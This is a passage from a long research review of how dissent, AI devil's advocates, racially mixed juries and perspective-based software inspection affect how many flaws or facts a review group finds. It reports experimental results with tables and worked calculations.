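Two German experiments come closer to settling the matter because they varied both real disagreement and the assigned role. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three. The researchers asked each person which alternative they preferred, then formed some groups whose members all agreed and others with a majority and a minority. Only some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy.

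The outcome measured was the kind of information a group sought. Groups tend to look for information that supports the alternative they already prefer, a form of confirmation bias. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. The group's confidence explained an important part of this difference. A group that feels sure of its choice sees little reason to look for evidence against it, and a member who sincerely prefers another option makes it harder to feel sure.

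Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report the same ranking in a review of their research on groups of two to seven people. Devil's advocacy reduced confirmation bias, but less than real disagreement did.

That ranking explains how the management researchers and Nemeth could both be right. Suppose a panel with no critic finds four of a product's ten flaws, a panel with an appointed advocate finds five, and a panel with a sincere dissenter finds seven. Researchers who compare the advocate with no critic will recommend appointing one, while those who compare the advocate with the sincere dissenter will find the advocate disappointing. Some disagreement remains, because Nemeth holds that the advocate does not stimulate better thinking at all, whereas Frey and Schulz-Hardt found a benefit in how groups search for information. Listing one's thoughts and choosing what to read next are different activities,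 and an advocate may affect only one of them.

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) used a similar design to study escalation of commitment, in which people continue with a losing course of action or invest even more in it. Participants first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. They then made several decisions in a row in groups of three, with or without real disagreement and with or without an appointed devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an appointed advocate.

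This result suggests that groups may not need to choose between an assigned critic and a sincere dissenter. A formal procedure may give the minority's doubts a place in the discussion, so that the majority cannot simply outvote them. Members may also listen more carefully to an appointed critic when they know that someone in the room has real doubts. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Less escalation also does not always mean a better decision, since some losing investments recover, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups behaved rationally.

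Organisations cannot always find a sincere dissenter among their own staff, especially when they have hired people who think alike, so they may have to look outside. Spirituality & Health recounts that when Mother Teresa was a candidate for sainthood, the Church heard from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence. That would fit her experiments, but this case has no comparison group either.

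### Facts that only one member knows

In the experiments so far, the dissenter mainly contributes a different opinion. Review panels also need members to contribute facts that nobody else has. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them knows.

Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Candidate B has four strengths, and all three people know about all of them. Candidate A has six strengths, but each person knows about only two, with no overlap. Each person therefore prefers B, with four known strengths to A's two, even though the three of them together know of six for A.

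Discussion often fails to correct the mistake. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained this partly as a matter of probability. If each member mentions any fact they know with probability *p*, a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability *p*. A fact known to all three comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)³

which is the coverage formula again. With *p* = 0.4, each of B's strengths has a 78% chance of coming up, so the group hears about 3.1 of the four on average. It hears about only 2.4 of A's six. The discussion still favours B, even though nobody has hidden anything or argued unfairly. For A's strengths to outnumber B's on average, 6*p* has to exceed 4[1 − (1 − *p*)³], which requires *p* to be above about 0.63.

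A dissenter can help by keeping the discussion going, which gives members more chances to mention what they know. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in their original experiment, but later results were more favourable. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when no member initially preferred the best candidate. These groups introduced and repeated more information and discussed it in a more balanced way. A dissenter can therefore help even when wrong, as Nemeth also argues.

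*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews evidence that people give less weight to facts that only one member knows, even after hearing them. Nobody else can confirm such a fact, and people consider their own information more valid than other people's. They also find new information more credible when it supports the option they already prefer. As a result, someone can hear every fact needed to identify the best option and still stick with the wrong one.

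In his own experiment, Klocke explained two biases to groups, one favouring shared information and the other favouring initial preferences, and demonstrated them with group exercises. The trained groups discussed more information and were less biased towards their initial preferences, but their decisions were no better. Real disagreement improved decisions in groups without the training. Decision quality was related to how individual members evaluated the information, not to how the group exchanged it. The training helped with finding but not with recognising, as those terms are used for the ChatGPT and Tessa cases.

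A more promising approach is to tell the group who knows what. Stewart and Stasser (1995) gave three-person groups of students information about candidates for student body president, and each member received extra facts about a different candidate. The researchers told some groups which member was the expert on each candidate, and these groups mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. When groups had to write down everything they could remember, those told about the experts were also more likely to include such facts once someone had mentioned them. Klocke lists the intervention in a related experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum among the few that had improved decisions on hidden-profile tasks.

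The announcement probably makes the expert aware that nobody else will supply these facts and gives the others a reason to believe a claim they cannot check. Both effects depend on the expert having the knowledge. Stewart and Stasser tested a true label, which corresponds to assigning an insider to find niche flaws. Announcing that an engineer is the group's expert on eating disorders would give the engineer the same authority without the knowledge, and colleagues might then stop looking for problems in that area themselves.

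### AI systems that dissent in human groups

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, point out that a human advocate who challenges powerful colleagues risks ostracism. An AI system can argue against a group without that risk and without getting tired. But an AI system that announces itself as the devil's advocate is obviously playing a role, and Nemeth's experiments give reason to expect a weak effect on the listeners. Several recent experiments have tested AI dissenters in human groups, including some dissenters that people took for human. This is different from having AI models play personas for one another.

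*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) recruited 224 university students for small-group work. Thirty groups had three human members, 33 had two humans and a supportive AI, and 34 had two humans and a contrarian AI. The researchers told participants only that they would work with "two other online students", and revealed the AI afterwards. The contrarian AI's dissent was therefore assigned, but the students had good reason to think it was sincere.

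The contrarian AI did not detectably improve listeners' thinking, which suggests that believing a dissenter is sincere is not enough. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), which used the same three conditions, scored how well people supported or qualified their moral claims. The average was 0.76 in all-human groups, 0.77 in groups with a contrarian AI, and 0.86 in groups with a supportive AI. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) also found no significant differences in how much the human members wrote or how equally they took part.

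In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), teams of two people and a contrarian AI had lower psychological safety than all-human teams, meaning that members felt less able to speak up without embarrassment or punishment. Discussion quality was also lower with the contrarian AI and higher with a supportive one. These findings don't contradict Nemeth's, because Nemeth measured private thoughts and solutions, and people can find a discussion unpleasant and still think harder because of it. But if members of a review panel are reluctant to speak, the panel may miss facts that only they know. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* found that dissent has greater cognitive benefits in groups with an accepting climate.

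Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 96 participants to 24 groups, each with three high-power seniors and one low-power junior who held a minority view and so had good reason to keep quiet. In one condition, an AI system posted a counterargument, usually as a question, after every eight turns of conversation. In another, the junior could also send the system private objections. It paraphrased these and posted them as its own among the counterarguments it had generated, so that the seniors could not tell them apart.

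The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The private channel, meant to protect the juniors, increased their participation but lowered their psychological safety and satisfaction. Lee and colleagues warn that passing objections through an AI can cause a group to discount human dissent. Seniors who receive an objection through the channel no longer know that a colleague believes it, and that knowledge made dissent effective in Nemeth's experiments.

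An AI advocate may be more useful for supporting a sincere dissenter than for replacing one. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) also tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with junior members, one of whom said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." This is consistent with Greitemeyer and colleagues' finding that escalation fell when groups had both real disagreement and an appointed advocate. But another junior thought the AI was not worth the mental effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

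AI's effect on group decisions is mixed. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate could improve teams' risk predictions under the right conditions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,475 people were assigned to 281 groups for a hidden-profile task that involved choosing a city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI facilitator increased information sharing by getting the least active members to engage more, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

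Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, obtained a better result with 138 groups of three, each choosing the best of three candidates for a faculty job. A system based on GPT-5 checked the chat every ten seconds and, if there were new messages, scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It intervened only if the highest score exceeded 70. The system did not know the candidates' attributes, so it could question a choice but not supply missing facts.

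Without the system, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when the system wrote to members privately and when it addressed the whole group. Most participants in the groups with the system received a devil's advocate message, but nearly all received a summary too, so the experiment cannot show how much the advocate contributed.

The measure also depended on agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the system were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a lone holdout to join a correct majority. That would help a hiring committee, but a red team can report a flaw without all its members agreeing.

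### Thoughts, choices and flaws

Most of these experiments measure what people think, choose to read or decide, and few count the failure modes a group finds. The measures are related, since someone who considers both sides of a plan is more likely to notice what is wrong with it. But Nemeth's participants listed thoughts and solutions, and a person can produce many of both without finding a flaw. The information-seeking results are a little closer to the work of a red team, because a red team has to decide what to test, and a confident one may keep choosing tests that the product will pass.

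The hidden-profile experiments come closest to measuring coverage, because the researchers know which facts each group could have brought up. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, each member held two private facts about the best candidate, for a total of six per group. Groups without the AI system revealed an average of 1.7 of the six, or 28%. Groups revealed 1.9 when the system addressed members privately, which was not a significant improvement, and 2.3, or 38%, when it addressed them together.

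Even with the AI system, groups left most of these private facts unmentioned, yet more than half of the groups chose the right candidate because they needed only enough facts to tell who was best. A red team that found 38% of a product's flaws would leave the other 62% in place. Its members would also have a harder task, because they would have to find the flaws, while members of the hiring groups had the facts on their screens and only had to mention them.

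## Juries of mixed and uniform race

Researchers who run mock juries can vary who the members are, whereas those who study dissent vary what one member of a group argues and why. The usual case for mixed juries is that people with different lives know different things, so a jury that excludes a group loses what that group's members know. Justice Thurgood Marshall made this argument in the 1972 US Supreme Court case *Peters v. Kiff*, writing that a jury without such a group lacks a viewpoint that "may have unsuspected importance". Samuel Sommers, a psychologist at Tufts University, tested the argument and found that it explains only part of the benefit, because White jurors themselves did better work when two of the other jurors were Black.

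### The courthouse experiment

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) compared 29 six-person juries, 15 with four White and two Black members and 14 with only White members. He put two Black jurors on each mixed jury because a minority of one tends to keep quiet or give in. Most participants were on jury duty at a county courthouse in Michigan, and the rest answered newspaper advertisements.

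Before the trial, each participant filled in a questionnaire like those courts use to select jurors. Half of the juries answered questions about violent crime in general. The other half answered questions about racism, including whether they had biases that might prevent them from judging a Black defendant fairly.

Everyone then watched a 30-minute video summary of a real trial, in which prosecutors accused a Black man of sexually assaulting two White victims. Neither victim could identify the attacker's face. The prosecution relied mainly on semen and hair that were consistent with the defendant's but not a definitive match, and the defence criticised the laboratory's methods. Afterwards, the participants privately recorded a verdict and an estimate of the probability that the defendant had committed the crime. The juries then had an hour to agree on a verdict while a camera recorded them.

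Three coders watched the recordings with a checklist of 46 facts from the trial. They could see each jury's racial composition but did not know what Sommers expected to find.

| Average per jury | Four White and two Black jurors | Six White jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deliberation | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts mentioned, of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors about the case | 4.1 | 7.3 |
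| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| Items of evidence noted as missing from the trial | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Race-related topics raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Mentions of racism | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The differences in case facts, errors, uncorrected errors and race-related topics were statistically significant. The difference in length was significant only after Sommers adjusted for how evenly each jury had split before discussion. The difference in missing evidence fell just short of significance, and the difference in mentions of racism could easily have arisen by chance.

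Mixed-race and single-race juries both corrected about two thirds of their errors on average, which does not support Sommers's claim that mixed juries were more likely to correct errors. Mixed juries left fewer errors uncorrected because they made fewer.

The juries also reacted differently when someone brought up racism. The topic came up in five all-White juries, and each time at least one member objected that it was not a proper subject for discussion. It came up in nine mixed juries, and members objected in only two. Such objections matter for review panels in general because they can lead a panel to drop a problem that one of its members has already noticed.

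### How the White jurors changed

Black jurors were the first to raise 4.70 case facts each, on average. The figure was 5.27 for White jurors in mixed juries and 4.32 for White jurors in all-White ones. If the White members of mixed juries had raised only 4.32 facts each, those juries would have mentioned

4 × 4.32 + 2 × 4.70 ≈ 26.7

facts, less than one more than the all-White juries. The actual gap was about 4.6, so the change in the White jurors accounts for roughly five sixths of it. This is an imperfect measure, since a juror who speaks early gets the credit for facts that others also remembered. But the errors show a similar pattern. White jurors made 1.21 errors each in all-White juries and 0.73 in mixed ones.

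Black jurors introduced an average of 0.80 race-related topics each, compared with 0.35 for White jurors in all-White juries. The argument that diversity adds information is therefore strongest for race, the subject on which the two groups' experiences differ most. Nearly all of the 46 case facts were unrelated to race, and any attentive juror could have remembered them.

Some of the change took place before the jurors discussed the case. In the private vote after the video, 50.5% of jurors in all-White groups voted guilty, against 30.7% in mixed groups. Part of the difference is explained by the Black jurors, only 23.3% of whom voted guilty, but White jurors in mixed groups also voted guilty less often (33.8%) than those in all-White groups. Since White jurors made up about 70% of the mixed groups, their lower rate accounts for 0.7 × (50.5 − 33.8), or nearly 12 of the 20 percentage points.

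Participants could see who else was in their group from the start, so White jurors in mixed groups may have watched the trial more attentively. Sommers suggests that they wanted to avoid prejudice and expected to have to justify themselves to a mixed group. In *Racially Diverse Juries Promote Self-Monitoring Efforts During Jury Deliberation*, Stevenson, Lytle and colleagues (2017) describe a related mechanism, in which people monitor their own behaviour because they worry about appearing prejudiced. Sommers did not measure these motives, and he acknowledges that White jurors may simply have wanted the others' approval.

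Asking people about racism is an easy way to direct their attention without changing who they are, so the questionnaires can be compared with mixed membership. Of the participants who answered the questions about racism, 34.4% voted guilty before discussion, compared with 47.1% of the others. The questions had no reliable effect on anything the coders measured in the discussions, whereas mixed membership changed votes and also led juries to cover more facts and make fewer errors. A few survey questions are a much weaker intervention than a designated role, so this result does not show whether assigning a role could have improved discussions as mixed membership did.

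### Later mock juries

Peter-Hagene (2019), in *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, placed two of her accomplices, either both White or both Black, in six-person juries whose other members were White. She also varied the defendant's race, which Sommers had not done. When the defendant was Black, jurors in mixed juries discussed more case facts than those in all-White juries, as in Sommers's experiment, but the difference was not significant when the defendant was White.

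Members of all-White juries discussed fewer facts when the defendant was Black than when he was White, while mixed juries showed no significant difference. This suggests that mixed juries help mainly when race is already an issue. The presence of Black accomplices may have led White jurors to treat a Black defendant's case as carefully as a White defendant's. The evidence is incomplete, however, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the two effects differ.

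Peter-Hagene also found that jurors were more mentally tired after deliberating in a mixed jury, although this was unrelated to their performance. Jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the White one whatever the jury's composition, which is harder to reconcile with a simple account of bias in all-White juries. The Russell Sage Foundation describes two studies by Mona Lynch that likewise found less support for convicting a Black defendant after group discussion, which the researchers had not expected. Participants in a mock trial may guard against prejudice more than jurors in an ordinary courtroom.

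Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera published two more experiments in 2022, which Bergold summarises in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In the first, 433 Black and White members of the public watched a mock trial and deliberated in juries of four to seven. Some juries saw a strong case against the defendant and others a weak one. Coders rated the reasoning in each statement, giving a lower score for repeating a fact from the trial than for pointing out a discrepancy between two accounts. Mixed juries reasoned at a higher level than uniform ones.

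The mixed juries were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one. This comparison is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether mixed juries reach more accurate verdicts. The test may have been too easy, since both kinds of jury already gave verdicts that matched the strength of the evidence, leaving little room for diversity to improve them. A harder pair of cases might have shown a difference.

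In *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations*, a dissertation with the same two-study design, Bergold (2017) reports that both majority and minority jurors made better contributions in mixed juries. Sommers had no all-Black juries for comparison, so he could detect a change only in White jurors. The change in minority jurors makes it more plausible that serving on a mixed jury affects jurors in general, because White jurors' fear of seeming racist cannot explain why Black jurors reason better.

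The second experiment created diversity among 329 students through a game with Monopoly money that made some feel temporarily richer and more powerful than others. Juries that mixed the two kinds of student reasoned better than juries with only one kind. The game taught the students nothing about a criminal trial, so the improvement must have come from how people behaved in mixed groups. Similarly, traders in the market experiment by Levine and colleagues priced more accurately in ethnically mixed groups, though they had no extra facts to draw on.

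A 2022 study by Hakstian and colleagues followed Sommers's design more closely and gave a less favourable result. *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, by Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, cites it as reaching somewhat different conclusions about how composition affects the breadth and accuracy of discussion. Other experiments therefore support the finding that mixed juries reason better, but the specific findings that they discuss more facts and make fewer errors are less secure.

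Larger studies have rarely tested racial composition directly. *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (2021) had 822 participants in 144 juries but did not systematically vary the juries' racial composition.

### Changing minds without changing the verdict

Better discussion does not necessarily give minority jurors an equal say in the decision. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a JOP Blog post by Karpowitz, Mendelberg, Elder and Ribar, describes an experiment in which several thousand Americans formed six-person civil juries. Each jury had to agree unanimously on how severely, from 0 to 8, to punish a company that had caused an injury. In one case, an employer had exposed a secretary to harmful radiation from a computer. The original researchers assigned people to juries at random, so the number of people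 of colour in each jury varied by chance.

People of colour favoured harsher punishment on average. After a first round of discussion, both White jurors and jurors of colour privately preferred harsher punishments if their jury included more people of colour. But the verdicts of these juries were no harsher than those of all-White juries.

This is partly because people of colour were usually outnumbered. But they also moved their jury's verdict towards their own view less than White jurors who disagreed with the group just as strongly. The disadvantage of being far from the group's view was about 50% larger for jurors of colour. The effect of sincere dissent, which worked so well on Nemeth's listeners, may therefore depend on who voices it.

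Elder and colleagues studied the discussions in 407 of these six-person groups to look for an explanation. People of colour spoke less than White members and were less likely to state their own preferences, even when the researchers accounted for differences in those preferences. Having a second person of colour in the group did not reduce the gap. Other members were also more likely to mention a dissenter's preferences when the dissenter was White.

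A recruit to a mixed panel who notices a harm but says little about it adds nothing to the panel's report. Sommers's results suggest that the other members may work more carefully with the recruit in the room, but this would not reveal flaws that only the recruit can recognise. A chairperson could collect written findings before discussion, so that a problem is recorded whether or not the person who found it speaks up.

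### What chance reveals about real trials

Comparing the verdicts of real mixed and all-White juries would be misleading, because lawyers help choose the jurors. They can reject some candidates without giving a reason. American law forbids them to do this because of race, but the rule is hard to enforce. If prosecutors remove Black candidates most often when the case against a Black defendant is weak, juries with few Black members will hear weaker cases, and comparing verdicts will understate the effect of the jury's racial makeup.

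The economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson avoided this problem by studying the jury pool, the group from which lawyers choose jurors. Courts summon people at random, so one day's pool may include several Black candidates and the next day's none, regardless of the strength of the case. If Black defendants fare worse on days with an all-White pool, the composition of the pool is the likely cause. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) describes such comparisons as common in recent research on juries.

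In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson applied the method to felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. The conviction rates were as follows:

| | No Black candidates in the pool | At least one Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Black defendants** | 81% | 71% |
| **White defendants** | 66% | 73% |

Juries drawn from all-White pools convicted Black defendants far more often than White ones. When the pool included at least one Black candidate, the gap disappeared because the conviction rate fell by ten percentage points for Black defendants and rose by seven for White defendants. A general increase in leniency would not explain the rise for White defendants.

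A single Black candidate could have this effect even when not chosen for the jury. A prosecutor who rejects that person has one fewer rejection to use on somebody else, so the rest of the jury may change. The Florida result therefore measures the effect of who was available for selection. Unlike the mock juries, it does not isolate how jurors behave when they sit beside a Black colleague.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2021), in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, used the same approach in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The court did not record jurors' race, so they used postcodes. For each neighbourhood, they calculated

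representation = (share of the jury pool) / (share of the adult population)

A value above 1 means the neighbourhood supplies more than its share of candidates. The most over-represented neighbourhoods supplied a quarter of the pool but had only 12% of the adults, while the least represented supplied another quarter and had 46%. The over-represented neighbourhoods were richer and had more White residents.

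They then examined 734 trials in which the defendant could receive a life sentence and the jury would decide both the verdict and the punishment. To check that the jury pools had been assigned at random, they tested whether the pools' characteristics were related to 14 features of the defendants and cases. Of the 168 relationships tested, five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so that chance alone would produce on average.

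Black defendants received longer sentences when the jury pool happened to contain more people from the over-represented neighbourhoods, but the effect was not significant for White and Hispanic defendants. Anwar and colleagues estimated that if every neighbourhood had its proper share of candidates, the median sentence for Black defendants would fall from 31.5 years to 16, counting an acquittal as zero years. They regard this reduction as an upper bound because they used population figures from 2000, which exaggerate the over-representation of fast-growing areas.

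The Texas result is less clearly about race than the Florida one. Black defendants did worse with pools from mostly White neighbourhoods, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included income, education and the share of foreign-born residents. People who live in mixed neighbourhoods may also judge Black defendants differently whatever their own race. Even without resolving this, a court that wanted fairer pools could send more summonses to under-represented neighbourhoods, as a handful of American jurisdictions already do.

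### Different verdicts and accurate verdicts

The jury-pool studies show that composition changes decisions with real consequences, which most experiments on dissent do not show. They cannot show whether the decisions improved, because nobody has an independent record of which defendants were guilty. Ten fewer convictions per hundred Black defendants could mean ten fewer innocent people convicted, ten more guilty people going free, or some of each.

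The Florida figures do reveal that juries made errors, even though they can't show which juries made more. Since chance determined the pools, Black defendants who faced all-White pools should have had cases about as strong as those who faced mixed pools. Suppose a perfect jury would convict a share *c* of either set. The error rate is then at least |0.81 − *c*| with all-White pools and at least |0.71 − *c*| with mixed ones. Whatever the value of *c*, these two distances add up to at least

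0.81 − 0.71 = 0.10

Ignoring sampling error, the two error rates add up to at least ten percentage points. If *c* were 0.71, the all-White pools would account for all of that minimum, and if *c* were 0.81, the mixed pools would.

The closing of the racial gap does not prove that the mixed pools produced better verdicts. Equal conviction rates would be a sign of accuracy if the evidence against Black and White defendants were equally strong on average, but police and prosecutors decide which cases reach a jury, and they may apply different standards to the two groups. Fairness is still a strong argument for mixed pools, because a defendant's verdict should not depend on which day the court happens to hear the case.

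Sommers could measure the accuracy of jurors' statements because his coders could check them against the video. The juries' verdicts are much less informative. Eight of the 15 mixed juries acquitted the defendant and seven could not agree. Nine of the 14 all-White juries acquitted, four could not agree and one convicted. These outcomes alone give no reason to think that the mixed juries worked more carefully. A review panel that judges itself by its final decisions may likewise overlook a change in how well it examined the evidence.

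### Other traits and other teams

Jurors' backgrounds also affect verdicts outside the United States, and race is not the only trait that matters. In Sweden, political parties nominate the lay judges who sit with professional ones. The Duke Chronicle (2019) reports that Bayer and his colleagues studied the district court in Gothenburg and found that members of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, were far more likely to convict defendants with Arabic names. Political affiliation is much more closely tied to a person's opinions than age or race is, so it is a better guide to verdicts, but it gives little reason to expect a politically mixed panel to remember more facts.

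Benefits on the scale that Sommers found do not appear in studies of teams in general. In the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, the average correlations with team performance ranged from only 0.014 for demographic diversity to 0.042 for job-related diversity. To see how small these are, take two teams at random and bet that the more diverse one performs better. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance of winning the bet is

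1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation. This gives 50.4% for demographic diversity, 50.6% for cognitive diversity and 51.3% for job-related diversity, so the bet is hardly better than a coin toss.

The difference in the number of case facts between Sommers's two kinds of jury corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 on the same scale. The small size of his experiment probably explains part of the contrast. With 29 juries, a difference of less than about four facts would not have been statistically significant. An experiment of this size can detect only a large effect, and a significant result is likely to overstate the true one.

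The task probably explains some of the rest. Sommers chose conditions that he expected to favour diversity. All the jurors were equally qualified, the evidence was open to interpretation, and nobody could leave for another team. The defendant's race also gave White jurors a reason to be careful. A sales team or a board of directors may have none of these features. A red team testing a chatbot for racist answers shares several of them, while one looking for memory errors in the chatbot's software shares fewer. Even in the racism test, more careful testers may not know which answers would hurt people in the affected group, so that group's judgements need separate study.

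### A theorem about search methods

Advocates of diversity often cite a mathematical result from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem has a finite set of solutions, exactly one of which is best, and every solver agrees on how good each solution is. A solver is a fixed rule that leads from any starting solution to a stopping point that is at least as good. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement.

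The theorem needs three main conditions:

- **Difficulty.** No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- **Diversity.** For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the population can improve on it.
- **A unique best solver.** One type of solver has a higher average performance than all the others.

Hong and Page proved that a randomly chosen team of a suitable size will outperform an equally large team of the best individuals if these conditions hold and the organiser draws from a large enough population in which every type can turn up.

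For example, suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a team is equally likely to start from any of them. Solver A can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but gets stuck at 3. Solver B can get from 3 to 4 but gets stuck at 1 and 2. A averages 3.75 points and B averages 2.75. If many people of both types apply, the highest scorers will all be As. A team of As averages 3.75 however large it is, because they all get stuck at 3. A team with at least one A and one B always reaches 4.

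If half of the applicants are of each type, a random team of *n* people averages 4 − 1.5/2ⁿ points. A random pair averages about 3.63, which is worse than two As, because both members may be Bs. A random team of three averages about 3.81, which is better than three As. The advantage of random selection therefore depends on the team being large enough that it is likely to include both methods.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. The team of experts turns out to be many copies of one solver, so adding members doesn't help. The diversity condition guarantees that, for each obstacle, the population includes someone who can get past it, and a large random team will eventually include all of these people. In her view, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions and tells us little about real groups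 of capable people, who rarely have identical weaknesses. She also objected to using the mathematics to support social claims that it does not address.

Even if the theorem is more useful than Thompson allows, it is about methods of solving problems, not race, gender or age. Applying it to a demographically mixed panel requires evidence that the members search for solutions in different ways. The theorem also cannot explain why White jurors in Sommers's study raised more facts and made fewer errors on racially mixed juries than on all-White ones, because a solver in the model follows the same rule in every team.

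The model's other assumptions are also hard for a review panel to meet. Its solvers all recognise an improvement, but the engineers in the Tessa example might have mistaken harmful diet advice for one. The diversity condition also requires that somebody in the population can get past each obstacle. If an organisation recruits only from its own engineering department, and nobody there knows how a person with an eating disorder would read the chatbot's answers, a larger or more random team from that department will not help.

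## Software inspectors told to read as users, designers or testers

An organisation that can recruit only engineers might still get them to search in different ways by telling each one to read as somebody else. Software researchers have tested this idea in a long series of experiments on inspection, the practice of reading a document or program closely to find defects early, when they are easier to fix.

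These experiments measure coverage better than studies of juries or intelligence units. The researchers usually plant the defects, so they know how many a team has missed. They also recruit people from one company or university course and assign them different viewpoints, so the readers differ mainly in their instructions. However, somebody in software development had to think of each planted defect. The documents are therefore unlikely to contain problems like Tessa's diet advice, which a product's own engineers might not recognise as a problem.

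### How perspective-based reading works

Inspectors traditionally read either with a checklist or with no particular method, which researchers call ad hoc reading. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, list several weaknesses of checklists. The questions usually come from past defects, so inspectors may overlook new kinds. Checklists often have too many questions and too little advice on how to answer them, and every inspector has to check everything.

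In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the viewpoint of someone who will depend on the document and does a piece of that person's work. If the document lists the requirements for a planned system, each reader builds something from it:

- The user writes a user's manual, or a set of use cases, which describe how somebody would carry out a task with the system.
- The designer drafts a high-level design, showing the system's main parts and how they fit together.
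- The tester writes test cases. One technique, equivalence partitioning, sorts the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike, so that one test can stand for each group.

Inspectors follow a script that sets out what someone in their assigned role needs from the document, what to produce from it, and a few questions to answer as they work. In the version for NASA, an inspector reading as a tester writes at least one test for every requirement. The inspector also asks whether the document gives enough information, whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result, and whether a programmer could interpret the requirement differently.

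Suppose a requirements document says that a cash machine must "refuse large withdrawals" and gives no further detail. The inspector reading as a tester has to pick an amount to test and finds that nobody has set the limit. The one reading as a user has to write the manual and finds that what the customer will see on the screen is also undecided. Someone who only reads the requirement may miss both problems.

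A related method, defect-based reading, gives each inspector a class of defects to look for instead of a role to play. One checks that data types are consistent, another checks safety properties, and a third looks for ambiguous or missing information. The method resembles giving AI red teamers a category of harm to look for.

### The NASA experiment

Basili, Green and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on professional developers at NASA and published the results in 1996 as *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Twelve developers took part in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in the main run in June 1995. They read generic requirements documents for a cash machine and a parking garage, with 29 and 27 planted defects, and two documents from NASA's flight software, with 15 defects each.

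On the first day, everyone read one document of each kind using NASA's usual method, which relied on a list of known concerns. Two days later, each person learned one perspective and applied it to the other two documents. Everyone worked alone, and the researchers then simulated teams of three by combining their lists of defects. A perspective team had one user, one designer and one tester, while a team using the usual method could have any three people.

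Simulated teams leave out the effects of meetings, but this probably matters little for a count of defects, because several inspection experiments found that teams lose about as many defects in real meetings as they gain. The table gives the average percentage of defects found.

| Documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, perspectives |
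|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, 1994 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| NASA, 1994 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Generic, 1995 | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| NASA, 1995 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

The perspective teams did better in all four comparisons, and both 1995 differences were statistically significant. For individuals, only the 1995 difference on the generic documents was significant.

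The main weakness is that everybody used the usual method first. The researchers chose this order because people who had learned a perspective might not be able to stop using it, but practice could therefore explain some of the improvement. Tiredness may also have distorted the results. Participants read the generic document second on the first day and first on the day of perspective reading. If they tired during the day, this would have made perspective reading look better on the generic documents and worse on NASA's.

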